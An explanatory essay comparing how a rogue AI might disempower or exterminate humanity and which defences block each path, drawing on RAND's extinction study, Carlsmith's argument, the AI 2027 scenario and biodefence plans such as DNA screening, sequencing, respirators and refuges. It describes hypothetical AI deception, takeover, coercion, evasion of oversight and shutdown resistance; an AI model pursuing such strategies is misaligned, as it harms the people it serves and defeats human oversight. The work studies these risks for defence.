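# Defences against AI disempowerment and AI extermination, and how to divide effort between them

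## What an AI would need to disempower humanity, and what it would need to exterminate it

Writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often concerns a rogue AI, a system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Such a system could disempower humanity or exterminate it. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI while most or many people remain alive. Extermination means that the AI deliberately kills every human, so a catastrophe that leaves enough survivors to rebuild does not count, however many people die. Takeover is the act of seizing control from humans, whatever happens to them afterwards.

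Public debate tends to use the word "doom" for both disempowerment and extermination. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who estimate the probability of doom mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, puts the probability at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Although their ranges are similar, the two men may well be forecasting different events, and Hinton calls such numbers a gut feeling.

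*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it. A large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of a disaster that killed billions could still control their own affairs. Sienicki and Sienicki add that permanence needs a separate argument, because humans could lose control for a long time and later regain it.

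On 14 May 1940, the fifth day of the German invasion of the Netherlands, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. The Dutch army surrendered, and nine million people came under German rule. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, an essay from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, uses the episode to argue that conquerors seldom need to kill many of the people they conquer. The bombing killed roughly one inhabitant in 8,000. Killing all nine million would have been far harder, and the Germans did not need to do it to get the surrender. The essay doesn't mention that this takeover was temporary. A Dutch government carried on in London, the Dutch had powerful allies, and the occupation ended in 1945.

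### The RAND study of extermination

The Observatory was replying to the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

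Nuclear weapons came out as the weakest of the three. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Detonations over the most fuel-dense places on Earth would still raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would survive and could repopulate the Earth.

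The team also considered three ways an AI might start such a war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length. A government could put AI into its chain of nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or falsified technical data, or it could gain unauthorised control through computer networks. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". The Observatory fairly replies that the study still treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. Even if it could not exterminate humanity, an AI that could credibly start a nuclear war could use coercion by threat, which is gaining obedience by threatening mass killing, or by killing some people to frighten the rest.

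Pathogens came closer to being a plausible means of extinction. Vermeer puts the smallest population that could eventually revive the species at a few thousand people. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive. To get below a few thousand, an attack would have to spare no more than about one person in every two or three million. The team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would then have the harder task of finding and killing them one by one. The team could not determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

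Ordinary global warming, even if an AI sped it up, would not cause human extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no part of the Earth fit for humans. Vermeer's team called this deliberate geoengineering "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The physics of the scenario is strong, but the AI's part in it is weak. The team admitted that they could not see clearly what an AI would contribute, and somebody would have to make and store the gases for a long time without international monitors noticing.

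These verdicts consider each weapon alone, but a capable attacker might combine them. According to the study, a pathogen could be less than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes followed on the surviving population centres, and a small remnant of humanity would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The Observatory's more basic objection is that an AI much smarter than the RAND team would have no reason to limit itself to three methods the team could think of. This is a good reason to doubt that any list of scenarios is complete. It is a weaker objection to the study's list of what an attacker would need, because most of those requirements would also apply to methods nobody has thought of yet.

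### Four requirements for extermination

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any one of them.

1. **The objective.** None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would have to aim at extinction and keep at it through a long series of difficult steps.
2. **Control of key physical systems.** It would need the means to launch the weapons, make the chemicals or produce and spread the pathogens. In the pathogen case that calls for human helpers or for generally capable robots.
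3. **The ability to persuade and deceive humans.** People would have to help without understanding what they were helping with, and the AI would have to stay hidden long enough to finish.
4. **The ability to operate without human maintainers.** As people died, so would the workforce that keeps power stations and data centres running, and the AI would still have survivors to hunt.

Two separate arguments support the fourth item. RAND argues that the killing has a second stage, which an AI could not carry out if its servers had stopped running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-evaluation organisation METR, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AIs that wiped out everyone before they could sustain themselves "would be taking themselves down with us". This gives an AI a reason to hold back only if its goals require it to go on existing.

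The two arguments also require different degrees of self-sufficiency. Cotra counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply, mine quartz, make the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build data centres to house them. RAND's second stage might need only months or years of electricity and a supply of working drones. The gas scenario may not need even that. The RAND team listed three minimum capabilities for it: large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of exterminating humanity. Once enough of the gas is in the air, the AI doesn't need to do anything more. The fourth requirement is therefore a strong barrier against an AI that seeks its own survival or relies on disease, but a weaker one against an AI that does not care whether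 it outlives its victims.

### What disempowerment requires

Most of the work on what disempowerment would require comes from philosophy. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) argues that before we can judge how likely a takeover is, we need to ask what it means for AI to gain power and for humanity to lose it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the premises of the best-known argument about that likelihood, Joe Carlsmith's. On these premises, it will become possible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from ours and will seek power, and some of that power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers all of humanity.

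In Carlsmith's argument, an AI needs no particular hostility to people to disempower them, whereas exterminating them would require a much more specific aim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that the argument relies on power being useful to agents with many different goals, so very few starting goals would lead an AI away from seeking it. Some critics attack a different part of the argument, doubting that anyone can build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070, the date Carlsmith uses.

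Carlsmith's last premise, taken literally, implies a list of requirements that can be compared with RAND's. To govern the world, an AI needs to run on chips and electricity that people cannot simply take away, in enough copies to do the work of governments and armies. It also needs money or goods to pay and equip whoever acts for it. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and then hire people.

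An AI taking over must also defeat or capture every human decision-making body able to resist. A government, army or alliance that stays independent and able to fight can later reverse the takeover, as the Allies reversed the occupation of the Netherlands. Capture could happen through conquest, blackmail, bribery or deception, or without any struggle. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions slowly delegating one reasonable decision after another until formal authority remains but effective influence is gone. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) reports that Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, has since worked with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux on a model of how AI could erode human agency over time.

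An AI trying to disempower humanity could ignore people on remote islands, in high valleys or on submarines as long as they couldn't challenge it, whereas an AI trying to exterminate humanity would have to reach them too. For disempowerment, the hardest opponents to overcome would be the strongest and best-connected humans, above all the states with nuclear weapons.

Finally, the AI needs lasting compliance. Surviving people can strike, sabotage, conspire, teach their children to resent the arrangement and wait for a mistake. The AI has to prevent or outlast all of that for as long as there are humans, because one successful revolt in any generation would mean the disempowerment wasn't permanent. Extermination only has to be completed once, since it leaves nobody to revolt. But people could comply without living in misery or constant fear. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people could remain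 materially prosperous while having no say over where civilisation goes, and a population that lives well may be easier to keep quiet.

An AI could be ready to take over well before it was ready to exterminate humanity, because it could use living humans as workers. It would not need to automate mines, power lines and chip factories first if the people who run them now kept running them under its control. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

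Estimates of how long the gap between the two capabilities might last vary widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra considers it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty. He expects that a society in which an AI made all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carried them out would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do.

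They also disagree about how many people such a society would need. Cotra raises the possibility of a few thousand, filling gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots cannot finish are spread across the world. When a machine jams at a mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be there. Lee also doubts that people would accept the arrangement, which is the compliance problem. The more workers the AI depends on, the more people it has to keep obedient, and the more damage they can do by stopping work.

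No existing AI meets either set of requirements. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding their actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities would help an AI either disempower or exterminate humanity.

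### Sorting defences by the requirement they block

We can test any proposed defence by asking which of the listed requirements it blocks. An AI must meet every requirement on a list to achieve the corresponding outcome, so reliably blocking any one of them prevents that outcome. A measure that affects none of them doesn't help prevent it, even if the measure is useful for other reasons. Few measures can reliably block a requirement, so it also matters how much harder they make it to meet. A defence that prevents extermination can still leave an AI able to kill an enormous number of people, or to get its way by threatening to.

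Vermeer of RAND recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI is the cause. These measures defend almost entirely against extermination, because each makes it harder for an AI to get the physical means of killing everyone or to use them unnoticed. A smaller nuclear arsenal would also weaken an AI's ability to coerce people by threat. But none of the measures would deny an AI computing power, protect a government from capture or help people already living under an AI's control to escape it.

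Vermeer also favours investment in AI safety research, even for people who doubt the extinction argument, but he rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution. The Observatory disagrees with him about a shutdown and considers loss of control the more important threat. Safety research is the only measure he recommends that directly addresses an AI's objective. An AI that aims neither to rule people nor to kill them lacks the first requirement for both disempowerment and extermination.

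## Detecting and blocking engineered pathogens

Vermeer's team at RAND could not rule out a pathogen as a means of extermination, but they expected communities to isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, describes an attack that gives people no chance to do so. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 already runs the world and has spent months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen pathogens in major cities. They spread without symptoms until almost everyone carries them, then the AI triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

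In this story the AI takes over before it attacks, so the attack is not a direct lethal strike, which is an attempt to kill everyone without first gaining control over human institutions. Before a takeover, governments could still organise a defence against an attack, and the AI might prefer to keep its pathogens in reserve as a threat.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues that technologies already under development would make such a clean victory unlikely. He thinks a good chance of partial failure would be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would come through unharmed. The argument is weaker for an AI that expects people to shut it down anyway, since it has less to lose.

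*The four pillars* explains a more detailed plan by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, head of biosecurity at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and his team. The pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and vaccines and drugs. The first three do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. This matters because Soviet weapons scientists worked on germs that would defeat existing treatments, and no list of threats drawn up beforehand could be complete. But any pathogen has to get into a human body to do harm, and one that spreads widely leaves traces to look for.

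### How much AI helps an attacker today

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

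Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine finishers are too few to reveal a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step than people without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

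AI made a larger difference on tasks that involved no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI raised their accuracy on written and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, although they scored much the same as novices without it on long written answers about virology. The experiments suggest that AI supplied knowledge faster than practical skill.

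Neither experiment settles how dangerous a hostile AI would be. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and better ones have come out since. It also tested beginners working alone, whereas a hostile AI could hire skilled people or send the work to laboratories that run on robots. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that their non-profit, Sentinel Bio, is starting a programme to secure contract research firms and automated laboratories, which an AI would probably have to use because it could not do the physical work itself.

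### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory that needs a stretch of DNA usually orders it from a company that makes DNA to specification. A careful company first compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the order matches any of them, staff find out who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a firm that screens orders, writes that checks cost money, delay some orders and occasionally force a company to turn away business. A competitor that skips the checks may win the order instead, which is why much of the industry is asking for regulation.

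*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an executive order that made screening a condition of federal funding, and then to a second order in mid-2025 that left the requirement in doubt. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any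 job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy does not bind private buyers. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills to do so are pending in both chambers. An open letter of June 2026 asks for the same thing (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). The Decoder also reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread abroad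 in any case, because foreign suppliers will want American customers.

Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 are that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want the system kept secret enough that a bad actor can't tell which supplier might let an order through. But they warn that AI agents may already have made many screening protocols inadequate without further patches, and they would give the work lower priority if screening stopped being robust.

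*The four pillars* is more confident about the long run. It argues that if AI can redesign a pathogen to evade a check, AI should also be able to run a better check, because verifying a result is generally easier than producing it. This is true of mathematical proofs but less obviously true of biology, where the surest way to learn whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous would be an experiment that nobody should run. Screening also obstructs only attackers who have to buy DNA from someone else, so it would not stop an AI that controlled a manufacturer.

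### Sequencing everything in a sample

Doctors usually notice an epidemic because unusually many people fall ill, and ordinary laboratory tests detect known sequences. A new pathogen that causes no symptoms could escape both. HIV was spreading by 1959 at the latest, and doctors first reported cases in 1981.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic fragments in a sample, whatever they come from. Software then looks for an unfamiliar fragment that keeps turning up. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), calculates how large such a system would have to be to protect the United States. It assumes an airborne pathogen whose infections double every 1.6 days, about as fast as COVID-19 appeared to spread in China after the government lifted its restrictions. Starting from one case, the pathogen would infect half of the 340 million Americans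 by day 44. The study aims to detect it before 1 percent of people have caught it, which is about nine days before it reaches half.

They require the software to see the same stretch of the pathogen's genome 100 times in a day. Their assumed genome is 30,000 letters long. In wastewater from aircraft, they estimate, one fragment in 10,000 would come from the pathogen if every passenger had it, so one in a million would at 1 percent. Processing takes two days, during which the outbreak keeps growing, so the sample reflects only 42 percent of the infections on the day of the alarm. Each read is long enough to cover the chosen stretch from 79 starting positions. The number of reads needed per day is therefore

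(100 × 30,000) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.42 × 79) ≈ 90 billion.

Twelve high-capacity commercial sequencing cartridges a day would be enough. The team would also take nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day, since monitoring travellers may not detect a domestic outbreak early. The figures are rough. In the study's summary, the requirement is 145 billion reads for wastewater and 16 million for the swabs, but the detailed calculation gives 515 million for the swabs. Patel and colleagues call the work neither precise nor conclusive.

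*The four pillars* sets a stricter target, detecting a pathogen when about 0.1 percent of people have caught it, and estimates that initial programmes would cost less than $100 million a year. Detection at that point would give about a month's warning if infections double every three days, and two weeks at RAND's faster rate.

No country yet has a system on this scale. The United States already samples travellers and wastewater, but it tests the samples for particular known pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Defense Department's threat reduction agency have paid for laboratory work on the broader method, and the British government has announced a system for hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. This work depends mainly on public money.

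An alarm would also leave officials with a hard decision, because the software can flag a new microbe but can't tell how severe the disease will be. In the AI 2027 attack, nobody falls ill until the chemical arrives, so governments would have to close workplaces and hand out respirators based on a genetic sequence alone, though signs of engineering would help persuade them. The RAND study assumes that officials act quickly and the public cooperates, which COVID-19 gives some reason to doubt.

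### Cleaner air and reusable respirators

Ventilation replaces the air in a room, and filters remove particles from it. Ultraviolet light inactivates germs still in the air. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength than the light from ordinary germicidal lamps and penetrates skin much less, so its advocates hope to use it in occupied rooms. *The four pillars* also suggests triethylene glycol, a vapour that seems to kill germs and to be safe to breathe. The United States makes enough each year to treat all its industrial floorspace continuously, but the plan calls for more studies of safety and effectiveness first.

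Engineers compare these methods in equivalent air changes per hour. A device that provides one equivalent change removes as many live germs in an hour as replacing the room's air once. Patel and colleagues recommend equipment that provides 2.5 equivalent changes in every essential workplace. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of germs is inversely proportional to the total removal rate. The equipment would raise a stuffy room from one air change per hour to 3.5, which cuts the concentration by a factor of 3.5. It would raise a well-ventilated room from three changes to 5.5, which cuts the concentration by a factor of only 1.8.

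The RAND team estimates that ten million portable filters would cost $50 each, or $500 million in total. These would protect vital workplaces but not most homes, schools and restaurants. Filters also do little to stop transmission between people who are very close to each other, because germs pass between them before any device can clean the air.

Respirators protect the wearer wherever the air is contaminated. *The four pillars* compares five types by their protection factor, which is how many times fewer particles the wearer breathes in than someone without a respirator.

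| Equipment | Price per unit | Daily cost per wearer over six months | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 | under 10 |
| Disposable N95 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 | 10–100 |
| Reusable elastomeric half-mask | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 | 100 to over 1,000 |
| Powered air-purifying respirator | $600–2,500 | $5–15 | about 10,000 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 | about 1 million |

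The elastomeric mask, a rubber-like half-mask with replaceable filters, costs no more per day than disposable N95s and keeps for over ten years in storage. If it filters exhaled as well as inhaled air, two wearers with a protection factor of 100 each reduce transmission between them 10,000-fold. Disposable N95s might not be enough. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis in which they fail to keep indoor workers safe from a disease as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

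The 10,000-fold figure applies only while both people wear their masks. If a tenth of a worker's exposure happens unmasked, while eating, sleeping or talking to family, masks can reduce total exposure by at most tenfold. The RAND team therefore suggests that people may have to wear respirators at home and sleep in separate rooms to protect themselves against a silent pathogen.

RAND would buy masks for 16 million vital workers at $25 each, for $400 million. *The four pillars* aims for 30 million American masks by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. At RAND's ratio of vital workers to population, the world would need about 390 million masks, costing nearly $10 billion. The two plans agree closely but are not independent, because Open Philanthropy helped fund the RAND study. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

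Stockpiles are far short of this. Most of the respiratory equipment in storage and in use is disposable, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic*. The American national stockpile invited offers to supply elastomeric masks in 2021, but Patel and colleagues could not tell from public information whether it holds any. They expect that the government will have to pay, since private buyers won't keep enough factories busy between pandemics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes separate stockpiles for infrastructure workers. Philanthropists could buy a large share if the price fell far enough.

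### Vaccines and drugs

Respirators and filters are meant to keep power stations, hospitals and laboratories working until scientists can make a vaccine or a drug. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. If nothing slowed it, the silent pathogen in the RAND study would infect half the United States in about six weeks, so even a vaccine developed several times faster would come too late for the first wave.

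*The four pillars* treats this layer as unfinished. Its estimate of less than $1 billion for widespread protection covers only the other three pillars, and it calls it an open question whether medicine could counter every possible biological weapon, though its author suspects it could in theory. In the United States, a federal coordinating body called the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise runs the work. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* credits it with doing well against the known threats of the 2000s and 2010s, which would not include an engineered pathogen.

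Buterin hopes for treatments that strengthen the immune system in general and that people could make locally and take before anyone had identified the pathogen. He expects easy gains because humans evolved in small populations that lived mostly outdoors. He presents this as an intuition, and accordingly assumes only a small benefit in his calculation.

### Multiplying the layers together

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when R stays below 1. Buterin estimates that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, quickly telling infected people that they need to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to respiratory immunity by a factor of 1.5. He puts the combined effect at "perhaps 10-20x" (the product of the three is 18), which he says would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

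Measles is the hardest natural test, with a commonly cited R of 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 gives an R between 0.7 and 1.0, so the claim holds, but only barely at the upper end.

The result depends heavily on adoption. If only half of contacts take place in treated air, half of the transmission continues as before and the other half falls to a quarter, which leaves 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original. The reduction is then 1.6-fold instead of fourfold. The table applies the same reasoning to the other layers, assuming that people mix at random and that those who adopt one measure are no more likely than anyone else to adopt another.

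| Adoption | Air | Quarantine | Immunity | Combined | R for measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Half of contacts in treated air | 1.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7–2.5 |
| Half of infected people quarantine | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 1.3–2.0 |
| Half adoption of all three | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.2–6.3 |

With the other two layers complete, about 83 percent of contacts would have to take place in treated air to hold measles at an R of 1, even using the lower estimate of 12 for its basic reproduction number. RAND's ten million filters would fall far short of this because they are only for vital workplaces. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. Buterin replies that the scenario assumes an AI able to turn fields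 into factories by 2030, so the second-best AI could surely fit lamps and filters in buildings.

Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that the layers work independently, but people who refuse a test are likely to refuse an immune booster too. If the same half of the population adopts both quarantine and the booster, the two together cut transmission by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.8 if the choices are unrelated. A silent pathogen would reduce the protection more, because nobody quarantines until a test can recognise the infection. Until then, the threefold reduction from quarantine disappears, the total reduction falls to sixfold, and a pathogen as contagious as measles has an R of 2 to 3. Buterin relies on widespread sequencing to close this gap quickly, so those two defences could fail together.

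Several pathogens released at once would strain some layers of defence more than others. Filters, ultraviolet light, respirators and sequencing work against all of them, but each pathogen might need its own vaccine and its own test. If a defence had a 90 percent chance of stopping each pathogen, independently of the others, at least one of twelve would get through 72 percent of the time. The chances would not be independent, since the same filters would face every pathogen, but a 90 percent success rate is still much less reassuring against twelve pathogens than against one.

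A defence that fails to stop an epidemic may still prevent extermination. In a simple epidemic model with an R of 2.5, the outbreak ends with about 11 percent of people never infected. Worldwide that is nearly 900 million people, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer gave as the threshold for recovery. The model ignores repeated releases and drones, both of which a determined attacker would use. Even so, an AI trying to kill everyone would have a great many people left to find after the outbreak.

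Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, and that the attack in AI 2027 probably goes more smoothly than a real one would. He disagrees with Buterin mainly about who would be left to prepare. He expects power to be so concentrated by the time of an attack that no rival with a trustworthy AI could build the countermeasures in time, and he thinks the leading AI might sabotage them. Buterin's argument requires that the attacker does not control all the forces protecting different places, cannot hack every defence at once, and has not talked people out of defending themselves.

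### Mirror-image bacteria

Buterin concedes that his biological arguments do not cover "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to it, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to eat it. In the worst case, according to *The four pillars*, one such organism could infect people, animals and plants, persist in soil and dust, and spread worldwide within several months.

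Calculations based on R no longer work here, because people would catch the infection from their surroundings. Quarantining the sick would not help much. Masks that cut transmission between two wearers 10,000-fold would protect each wearer only 100-fold against contaminated dust, because the dust passes through only one mask. The plan leaves open whether this would be enough for outdoor work, and suggests better masks, or improvised powered respirators worn over ordinary masks.

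RAND's equivalent is a "saturating" scenario, in which an airborne pathogen multiplies in the environment. The team proposes full-body suits and shelters that push filtered air outwards so that no outside air leaks in. Its main recommendation is to build and test prototypes, a sign of how early this work is. *The four pillars* suggests that ordinary buildings could do the same job. Household insulation might serve as an emergency filter, a furnace fan could push air through it, and people could make a disinfectant from salt water and an electric current. The paper aims for a guide by the end of 2027 that lets randomly chosen people convert a building within two weeks and cut the germs inside by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. The development work would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The paper describes the household version as speculative and invites people to look for ways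 it could fail. A converted house would protect the people inside but not crops, which mirror bacteria might also infect, and somebody would still have to go out for food, water and power.

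## Refuges for survivors

A refuge is a place stocked and isolated so that its occupants can survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. Two papers published together in the journal *Futures* reached different conclusions about refuges. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, thought they were promising and worked out what a good one would need. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubted that they would add much, given the people who would survive anyway.

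### What a refuge has to provide

Baum and his co-authors want a refuge to be isolated, secret and self-sufficient, with people living in it all the time. Their ideal is surface independence, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface. A refuge could achieve this underground, underwater or in space.

A refuge needs a permanent population, isolated before exposure, because people who run for shelter after an alarm may bring the pathogen in with them. But residents need relief, and each new crew may also bring in infection. Infections with the fast pathogen in RAND's biodefence study double every 1.6 days. If a crew of 150 enters on the day when 1 percent of the population has it, the chance that at least one of them is infected is 78 percent. If they had entered 16 days earlier, when infections were about a thousand times rarer, the chance would have been about 0.15 percent. Several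 refuges that change crews on different dates would therefore be much safer than one. A pathogen that spreads for months before anyone notices it, as in AI 2027, would leave far fewer uninfected crews.

If the pathogen persists outdoors, the occupants also need clean air. Patel and colleagues describe three ways to get it, which a shelter would probably combine. The shelter can clean incoming ventilation air with filters or ultraviolet light. It can reduce leaks of untreated air, either by sealing gaps in the walls or by using fans to keep the pressure inside higher than outside. It can also run more filters indoors to catch whatever still gets in. As a benchmark for sealing, energy-efficient homes built to the Passivhaus standard leak at most 0.6 of their air volume an hour at a test pressure of 50 pascals.

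Water and food are easier, since anything sealed in containers before the release stays clean, and boiling, cooking or filtering should deal with the rest. The RAND team is not confident that this would always be enough. Stores also take up space, so a refuge could instead grow plants, which freshen the air, or synthesise food chemically, which uses less energy, though the food may taste worse. An underground bunker with a power supply also overheats unless it can pass its waste heat to the surface, groundwater, rock or ice.

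The occupants then have to know when to come out. Radiation is easy to measure, and its decline is predictable. Cobalt-60, which a "cobalt bomb" would scatter, loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so about 3 percent would remain after 26 years. A pathogen is harder to judge, because it might survive in animals or soil. Patel's team assumes that drugs against an organism such as a mirror bacterium could be made only if the essential workforce remained intact, and would take at least a year. The occupants of a lone refuge could not count on anyone outside to make them. A hostile AI that was still running could forge a radio message that the danger had passed, and any reply would reveal where the refuge was.

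### Refuges that already exist

According to Beckstead, a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when others could not. Most catastrophes on his list fail one of the last two conditions, because they would either kill the people in the refuge too or leave plenty of survivors outside it.

Some places already provide part of what a refuge needs. According to BBC Science Focus, Switzerland has 360,000 underground shelters with room for more than nine million people, and at the end of 2024 it announced plans to renew them. Beckstead writes that the communal shelters stock four and a half months of food. He also describes an American company, Vivos, that was building private shelters for 1,000 people each, with a year of food. Nuclear submarines can stay submerged for over 90 days with more than 100 people aboard. More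 than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live far from the routes epidemics travel and already know how to live without modern technology.

These peoples might keep the species going without ever rebuilding an industrial civilisation. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that industrial technology grew out of a particular scientific culture that may never have arisen outside Europe. If he is right, a refuge full of engineers and doctors could matter even if other people survive. Beckstead thinks this may be the best argument for refuges after a period of intense destruction. In a social collapse, he thinks their most likely benefit is coordination, because they would gather skilled people, food and tools in one place while other survivors were scattered. Even so, he guesses that ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security and wider stocks of food and skills would help more than refuges.

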